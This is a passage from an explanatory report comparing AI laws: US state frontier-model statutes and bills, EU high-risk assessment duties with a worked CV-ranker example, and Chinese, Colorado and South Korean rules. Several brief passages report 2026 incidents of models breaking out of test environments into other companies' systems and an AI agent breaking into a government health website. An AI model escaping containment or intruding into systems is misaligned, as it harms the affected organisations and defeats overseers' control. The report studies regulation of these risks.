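| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
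| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of models used internally | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and any change will need a new law.

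Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Its supporters had reason to compromise, because in 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. The concessions helped produce a law Newsom would sign, but most of them removed ways for outsiders to check whether companies were telling the truth, or made it cheaper for companies to lie.

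### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to SB 53.

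Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
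| Revenue that triggers the heavier duties | More than $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

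*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York will give developers 72 hours to disclose incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Investigators often know little after three days, so the early reports may be thin or wrong. But even a poor report on the third day is more useful than a good one on the fifteenth if a model is still running uncontrolled in someone else's network.

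New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, can also write rules under the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore require more detail in developers' reports without passing another law, which could matter more than the shorter deadline. The act also explicitly allows a large developer to argue that another person or company caused the harm, a defence SB 53 doesn't mention.

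### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an independent compliance check.

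A compliance auditor reads records and interviews staff to find out whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. In a safety test, by contrast, an evaluator tries to make Larch break into a network. Suppose Larch's developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can carry out cyberattacks, get a senior executive's approval before release and limit access to the weights. The auditor could ask for the dated test results, the signed approval and the access logs. If staff ran the tests a week after the release, the audit should reveal it.

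The auditor would say much less about whether the framework was adequate. Even if the framework let Larch complete 90 of 100 simulated attacks before it required any safeguards, a developer that followed it fully could pass. The yearly outside check in Anthropic's voluntary policy has the same limitation.

Even a narrow audit would help, because nobody outside a company can currently tell whether it ran the tests it described. Auditors may also make staff keep more careful records, and a vague framework would be harder to defend if an auditor reported that it contained nothing to check. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

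California has passed two laws that prepare for AI audits, but it does not yet require frontier developers to have them. Newsom signed both in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out certain audits. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

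### Trust but verify

The idea behind SB 53 came from a group of experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state should trust companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies should then check the companies' claims.

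If lawmakers write detailed rules early, they may entrench tests that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for better evidence, a serious accident may happen first. SB 53 is supposed to generate that evidence in the meantime, so that later laws can be more precise.

California's SB 53 relies more on developers' own reports than on verification. State officials can read what developers send them, and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives no official the power to inspect a developer's records or test its models. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models.

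Singer and colleagues support the approach and focus on how to make it work. Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so the group knows the subject well but its members aren't all independent. Singer and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims conflict. A developer can plan its computing power in advance, but outsiders can't easily check the figure. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but nobody knows it for certain until the year is over.

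Another question is how detailed frameworks should be. If Larch's developer writes only that it will "test appropriately", the attorney general will struggle to prove a violation. If the developer names an exact test and passing score, the test may be obsolete within months, as ExploitBench was for OpenAI. A reasonable compromise would be for frameworks to specify what changes slowly, such as who approves a release, how long testers get and what they must record, and to let developers update the tests.

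The third choice is how to sort information about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, and members of the public can also file reports. Some will be trivial, and some may mistake a chatbot's alarming answer for an escape. The office will need staff who can tell which reports concern a model that is actively evading control. It must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how much the reporting system has revealed.

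Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. SB 53 doesn't list recursive self-improvement among its catastrophic risks, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for automated research in their voluntary frameworks.

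### Is disclosure the right place to start?

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because it doesn't impose rigid technical requirements or require approval before release. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that disclosure leaves room to experiment and lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It also approves of the law's use of existing national and international standards.

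This is a good argument for a first law. In 2025 nobody knew which safeguards worked best, and a legislature that required specific tests would probably have chosen ones that the next generation of models made irrelevant. Disclosure also requires little extra work from the companies concerned, since most already published frameworks and system cards.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California's SB 53 is too weak to serve as a national standard. It objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

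The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because someone can support California's decision to begin with disclosure and still want companies' disclosures checked. The objection about verification is hard to answer, since false reports would mislead the lawmakers who are waiting for evidence. Illinois's audits should partly fix this problem from 2028.

Events in 2026 also weakened the case for going no further. Reason wanted rules to follow demonstrated risks, and that year models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. These incidents don't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but they demonstrate behaviour that lawmakers could previously dismiss as speculation. They also showed that SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly, since a disclosure law ought to collect evidence of near misses without casualties.

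### Bills that would go further

Newsom's position has changed considerably since his veto in 2024. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations he released in November 2026. They propose that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

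California lawmakers introduced two bills along these lines on 7 December 2026, but neither is law. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Both bills could change a great deal before a vote.

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. Developers would have to assess and address severe dangers, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of both bills, adds that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. Larch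 would then fall under the law without any extra training.

The evaluators would fill the largest gap in SB 53. An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has written down, while an evaluator working inside the company can watch staff make a decision and ask about it the same day. The state would assign the evaluators, so they would depend less on the company's goodwill than an auditor hired by the company would. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do.

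SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, aims to control the pace of AI development. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research and development, serving customers, and reducing risk, and an independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

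Limits on the share of computing power used for research would be easy to state but might not slow anyone down. Under a 50% cap, a company with 1 million chips could use 500,000 for research, then double that by buying another million chips. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27 would also allow limits on the speed of progress, which would apply however many chips a company bought but would require officials to measure progress reliably. He strongly supports AB 1, apart from some technical problems, and backs SB 27 more reluctantly. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

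California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both bills with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. He enforces SB 53 and is now asking for stronger powers than it gives him.

Congress could override much of this. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. Supporters of a single national rule can fairly say that developers shouldn't have to follow a different law in each state, though so far the three laws are similar enough that a developer could probably meet most of their requirements with one framework.

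SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law. If Congress passed the draft in 2027 and courts decided that it covered existing state laws too, its ban would run until 2030, and Illinois's audit requirement would lapse before any audits began.

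## What must be assessed when AI is used in decisions about people?

Some AI laws apply because of what a system is used to decide, unlike the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which apply to a few companies because of the computing power they used. A CV ranker small enough to run on a laptop won't help anyone build a weapon, but it could keep thousands of people from getting a job interview. Laws based on a system's use typically cover decisions about jobs, credit, education, housing and health care, and most place duties on deployers as well as developers.

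The EU AI Act calls such systems "high-risk". One annex lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Another lists regulated products, such as medical devices, that may contain high-risk AI. A developer can sometimes argue that its system poses no significant risk despite a listed use, but it must document the argument. Developers of systems that profile people, such as CV rankers, don't have this option. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

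### The developer's risk management system

The developer's main duty is to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the developer to start with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the product as intended. For example, the CV ranker might place women too low because it learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men.

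The developer must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might buy the tool to decide which CVs to read first, but then reject the bottom half unread. Once the product is on sale, the developer must evaluate any further risks revealed by data about its use.

The developer then chooses safeguards in a set order. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, for instance by stopping the tool from penalising career breaks. It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, such as a block on automatic rejections. It also has to give customers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training, but it shouldn't rely on a warning alone for a fault it could have fixed.

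Before the product goes on sale, the developer must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The CV ranker's developer might decide that the tool may miss no more than 25% of qualified applicants in any group. Setting the number beforehand prevents the developer from declaring whatever result it gets to be good enough. But the developer still picks the number, much as Microsoft's product teams do under the company's internal standard.

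The residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but it will usually be the developer, because biometric systems are currently the only listed use that can involve an outside assessor. The duty also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, the developer of a CV ranker doesn't have to stop an employer's managers from rejecting every pregnant candidate at interview.

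### The deployer's fundamental rights assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life or health insurance. A public hospital would therefore have to do this assessment before using the CV ranker to hire administrators, but a supermarket chain would not.

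The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one done by the developer, but must update it when circumstances change. The deployer sends the results to the national authority that supervises such systems, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

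*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The criticism of its scope is particularly strong for hiring, since most people work for private employers. These employers will have other duties under the Act, such as following the developer's instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system. EU data protection law also generally requires them to write an assessment of the risks that such profiling poses to applicants. But they won't have to cover everything on the Article 27 list or routinely report the results to an authority.

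### Assessing the CV ranker

Suppose a public hospital receives 2,000 applications a year for administrative jobs, half from men and half from women. It plans to have the tool rank the applications and its recruiters read only the top 540. All the figures here are invented.

The people affected are the applicants. The hospital should look separately at women, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities, and also at applicants with career breaks or foreign qualifications, whose CVs differ from the typical ones the software was trained on. The main harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of an interview. If other hospitals buy the same tool, an applicant it undervalues may get the same result at all of them, whereas someone rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try elsewhere.

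To estimate the risk, the hospital runs the tool on last year's applications, which its staff read in full at the time:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to staff | 250 | 250 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 300 | 240 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 200 | 150 |
| Qualified but missed | 50 | 100 |

The tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, a gap of 6 percentage points. But it misses 20% of the qualified men (50 out of 250) and 40% of the qualified women (100 out of 250), a gap of 20 points. If it had missed women at the same rate as men, 50 more qualified women would have reached a recruiter. An assessor who compared only the shortlisting rates might have thought the problem minor.

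These error rates depend on the staff's judgement of who was qualified. If last year's recruiters undervalued women too, the true gap is wider than the table shows. The hospital could ask two people to reread a sample of CVs with the names removed.

Small groups are harder to assess. Suppose 10 of the qualified applicants had disclosed a disability and the tool missed 5 of them. The measured error rate would be 50%, but with so few people the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The hospital would need data from many more applicants, and the developer is more likely to have that data.

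Data on disability and ethnicity are also legally sensitive. The AI Omnibus allows but doesn't require deployers to process such data to look for bias, where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The hospital would have to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

To oversee the tool, the hospital could have recruiters read a random tenth of the 1,460 rejected CVs without seeing the ranking. A recruiter who only confirmed the top 540 would never see the qualified applicants the tool had rejected. On these figures, 150 of the rejected applicants were qualified, so a sample of 146 would contain about 15 of them, probably 10 women and 5 men. The check would find few of the qualified applicants, but over a year or two it should show whether the tool was still rejecting more qualified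 women than men.

Complaints have to be resolved before someone else gets the job. The hospital might mention the tool in its rejection emails and promise that a recruiter who hasn't seen the ranking will reread the CV within five working days, before interviews start. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer must explain, on request, the AI's role in a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

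The hospital now has to decide whether to use the tool. Article 27 sets no maximum error rate, so the hospital could report the 40% figure to the authority and go ahead. But a rejected applicant might then use its record of the disparity as evidence in a discrimination case. A sensible hospital would ask the developer to fix the tool first, or use it only to sort CVs that recruiters would read anyway.

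### Scoring risks or examining rights

Article 27 leaves deployers to decide how to weigh their findings, while Canada's federal government uses a score. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, requires them to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment is an online questionnaire with about a hundred questions. Most concern risk, such as whom the decision affects and whether it can be reversed, and the rest concern safeguards, such as consultation and testing. The total score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels carry stricter requirements.

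Suppose a department's CV ranker gets 54% of the available risk points, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the questionnaire reduces the risk score by 15%, to about 46%, which is Level II. A person must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so the department could remove that requirement by describing good enough safeguards.

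A questionnaire is quick, treats departments alike and produces results they can publish. But someone had to choose how many points each answer is worth, and the questions are mainly about whether a department has a process for detecting bias, not how much bias it found. The hospital's tool could get the same score whether it missed 40% of qualified women or 20%.

HUDERIA is a voluntary assessment method adopted in November 2024 by the Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Assessors first study the system's context to find out which rights it might affect. They consult the people concerned, rate the possible harms and write a plan to reduce them. The ratings are based on each harm's likelihood and on three criteria from the UN's principles on business and human rights, which are gravity, scale and reversibility.

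The hospital would apply these tests to the right to non-discrimination. It would have to consider that the tool misses qualified women twice as often as qualified men and that a lost job is hard to restore. It would also talk to applicants, who might mention problems its staff hadn't thought of, such as a form that doesn't allow for years spent caring for a relative. This kind of assessment takes longer than a questionnaire, and two careful assessors could reach different conclusions. A large organisation could sensibly use a short questionnaire to sort its systems and save the fuller method for those that can do serious harm. ISO/IEC 42005 could help it design either method.

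### What the developer has to hand over

The hospital could test the tool on its own applications, but it couldn't easily find out what data the developer trained it on or how it performs for groups that rarely apply. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to supply instructions containing much of what a deployer needs:

| What the hospital has to work out | What the developer must supply |
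|---|---|
| Whether its planned use is suitable | The tool's intended purpose and the limits of its performance |
| Whom the tool might harm, and how | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks |
| Error rates by group | Expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups |
| How recruiters should oversee it | The oversight measures, and help with interpreting the results |
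| How to investigate a complaint | Where relevant, how to collect and read the tool's logs |

The phrase "when appropriate" gives developers some discretion to withhold results by group. The developer of a CV ranker would find it hard to argue that such results were inappropriate, but it could publish them for men and women and omit those for disabled applicants. The hospital should ask for the number of people in each group as well as the error rates, and put both in the contract.

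Many hiring tools run on another company's general-purpose model, so their developers may not know how that model was trained. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's developer needs to comply.

If the hospital sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs instead of using the specialist tool, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The hospital then becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the developer's duties, including Article 9. The chatbot's original provider must normally help with documentation and testing, but under the amended Article 25 it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Model developers therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms. A hospital that ignored it could end up responsible for assessing a system it knew little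 about.

### Why the EU postponed these rules

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Act's general start date remained 2 August, except for provisions with their own dates.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the start mainly because the technical standards that would show developers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argued that keeping the original date would have added costs that outweighed the benefits. This argument is reasonable for Article 9, since a developer that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them when the standards appeared.

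It is less convincing for Article 27. A hospital doesn't need a technical standard to describe who applies for its jobs and how they can complain, and Microsoft already required its teams to compare results between demographic groups in 2022. The EU could have kept the original date for the deployers' assessments. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's original proposal a rollback of digital protections. Applicants face another 16 months in which public employers can use such tools without a fundamental rights assessment.

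Some products will be exempt for longer. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, although the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A developer could rush a CV-ranking system onto the market in November 2027 and then avoid major changes, including some that would make it fairer, though most software changes too often for this to work for long.

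The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. EU laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to automated hiring, so the hospital would be unwise to wait until December 2027 to check its error rates.

### California's privacy assessments

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law, under rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). A business covered by the law must complete a risk assessment before it begins high-risk processing of personal information. Examples include selling personal information, processing sensitive information and using automated technology for significant decisions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Training technology to make such decisions also requires an assessment,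 according to Faegre Drinker (2025), so both the developer of a CV-ranking tool and its customers may need to complete one.

Francis and Gluck (2025) explain in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* that the regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care, including decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. The regulations exclude advertising.

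The technology must also replace human judgement or "substantially replace" it. A business avoids this category if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply if an employer automatically rejects the bottom half of the ranking, but probably don't if a trained recruiter properly considers every CV. The hospital's plan falls in between, because recruiters would read 540 CVs and never open the other 1,460. If a Californian company did the same, the tool would in effect have rejected those 1,460 people, so the company should assume that the rules apply.

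Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Critics feared this would cover calculators and spreadsheets. StateScoop reports that Governor Newsom and industry groups urged the privacy regulator not to regulate too heavily, and that the regulator removed every reference to "artificial intelligence". The narrower wording excludes trivial tools, but it also excludes software that a recruiter could overrule but hardly ever does, provided the recruiter's review is genuine enough to pass the test. A separate, broader California employment regulation covers tools that merely influence a hiring decision.

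In *CCPA's New Era*, Clearwater writes that the assessment must record the purpose of the processing, the kinds of data, how the process works, its benefits and risks, and the safeguards. Relevant employees must take part, and developers have to give their business customers the information they need. The business then weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to itself, consumers and the public.

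Suppose the CV ranker saves an employer 400 hours of reading a year, worth $20,000 at $50 an hour, and makes the same errors as in the hospital's test. The employer would have to weigh that saving against 50 qualified women who lost the chance of an interview because the tool was less accurate for women. There is no agreed way to compare the two, and the employer making the comparison is also the one saving the money. The privacy law's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but a business that wants the tool can usually list enough benefits to justify using it.

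The regulator will see little of this reasoning unless it asks. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) requires businesses to submit a summary of their assessments, and an attestation that they completed them, by 1 April 2028 and every year after that. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, and how often they do so will probably determine how carefully businesses write them. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years, and one assessment can cover a set of comparable activities.

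From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must also notify people beforehand, give them access to information about its use and generally let them opt out. These rights may help a job applicant more directly than an assessment the applicant never sees.

### What is left of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further than California in 2024, when it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

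Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to postpone its own rules. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" and himself perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

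Colorado's new law removes the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent discrimination. It applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

Developers now mainly have to inform their customers. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the CV ranker's developer to tell employers about the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and risks, and categories of training data. The developer must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, notify employers of important updates, and keep records for at least three years.

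Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. If it contributes to a rejection, they must explain its role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". The law applies whenever the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and it explicitly mentions ranking. An employer in Colorado therefore can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter make the final choice, although that might work under California's privacy rules.

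The disclosure duty is weak because it covers only "known" limitations. A developer that finds its tool misses 40% of qualified women must disclose that, but it may have nothing to report if it never compares error rates. The law partly makes up for this by confirming that developers can be liable under existing discrimination law when customers use a tool as intended. Courts are to divide the blame between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. A cautious developer will therefore still want to test. New York City, by contrast, requires a bias audit before an employer uses such a tool.

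Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will generally get 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

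## What do China, South Korea and Australia require?

While Colorado was removing its impact assessment requirements, other countries were adding duties. China requires many organisations to submit AI research to an ethics committee. South Korea regulates both powerful models and sensitive uses under one law, and Australia plans to regulate frontier developers after an AI agent broke into a government health website.

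### China's ethics committees

Ethics review comes from medicine, where a committee must approve an experiment on people before it starts. China extended it to technology in rules that took effect on 1 December 2023. *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a law firm's briefing by 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), explains that Chinese policy on technology ethics had until then consisted mostly of broad guidance with few workable procedures.

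China's 2023 trial measures for science and technology ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, cover research that uses people or their personal data, and other work that could create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. A company that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on "sensitive" fields, and must provide the committee with staff, offices and money. The article that creates this duty doesn't define "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that its own work isn't sensitive.

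A Chinese company's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, in ethics and in law, and at least one person from outside the organisation. IBM, by contrast, chose the members of its ethics board itself.

The developer of a CV ranker would probably need a review, because it trains the tool on applicants' personal data. The committee would examine whether the developer had obtained and protected the data lawfully, whether the algorithm was fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the expected benefits justified the risks. It could approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The rules set no maximum error rate and, unlike the EU's Article 9, don't require the developer to choose one before testing. A committee could therefore approve a tool that missed twice as many qualified women as men if it didn't ask for error rates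 by sex.

### Projects that need a second review

Some projects also need a review by outside experts. The 2023 rules list seven kinds, three of which concern AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

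The company's committee reviews the project first. The company then asks the local or sector authority to convene a panel of at least five experts, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion. The panel therefore has more power than the outside evaluators in the EU, who can criticise a model but not stop its release.

A CV ranker probably wouldn't need the second review. Larch, the hypothetical frontier model, might need one if its developer offered it to the public as a chatbot, since a popular chatbot can influence opinion. The list doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, which dominate American and European safety frameworks. A model that was good at hacking would need the second review only if it fitted one of the three descriptions, such as by controlling a power station.

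### The AI measures of 2026

In 2025 China drafted separate ethics measures for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* and summarises their purpose as confirming that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. Under the draft, organisations that create AI algorithms, models or systems could set up a committee or outsource the ethics review.

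The industry ministry and nine other departments issued the final version in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should concentrate on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. They should also examine how developers selected their training data. These criteria are more specific to AI than the general criteria of 2023, but reviewers must still decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

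The final measures keep the second review by experts and add service centres that help companies identify risks and comply. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* argues that this turns ethics from a hurdle into a capability that companies can buy. The centres should help start-ups that can't find seven suitable committee members. A centre would also have less reason than a start-up's own staff to protect a favourite project. But it would know less about the technology and might come to depend on repeat customers.

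Under the draft, committees would review approved work again at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects that needed the outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. They would normally complete emergency reviews within 72 hours. Six months is a long time in AI development, so much depends on whether researchers tell the committee when a project changes.

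China is still working out how to apply the measures. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in regions that already host national AI pilot zones, citing algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the risks (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). In late August it was organising ethics review trials in several cities (姜, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). It is too early to say whether committees will often reject their employers' projects.

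### How registration differs from ethics review

Foreign accounts of Chinese AI rules usually focus on a separate system that has applied to generative AI services since August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion.

The company does the initial testing, with questions about prohibited political content, discrimination, privacy and other subjects. Under the technical standard for these tests, at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it is supposed to refuse. Officials then examine the application and can run their own tests. In practice, the company can't launch until they are satisfied.

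Ethics reviewers consider whether a research project should go ahead, whereas registering a product depends mainly on whether the state finds its answers acceptable. A model that a company uses only internally may need an ethics review but doesn't need to be registered. The 2023 ethics rules let a company skip the second expert review if another approval process already covers the project's ethics, so a public chatbot might get its main outside check from the internet regulator, whose priorities include controlling political speech.

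### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates models by computing power, as California does, and systems by use, as the EU does, but it imposes lighter duties than the EU.

Article 32 sets safety duties for the most powerful systems. Under the implementing decree, these duties apply only to systems that meet a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Larch took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would be exempt unless its developer trained it much further.

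A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't require the developer to publish a safety framework or to hire an outside evaluator. California's approach depends on outsiders comparing a company's conduct with its public promises, which may not exist in South Korea.

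The rules for sensitive uses cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These include energy, health care, transport, hiring and loan decisions. A company that offers such a product must first work out whether it is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If it is, the company needs:

- a plan for managing risks
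- a way to explain the system's results and main criteria, and to give an overview of its training data, as far as technically possible
- a plan for protecting users
- human supervision
- documents that show what it did about safety

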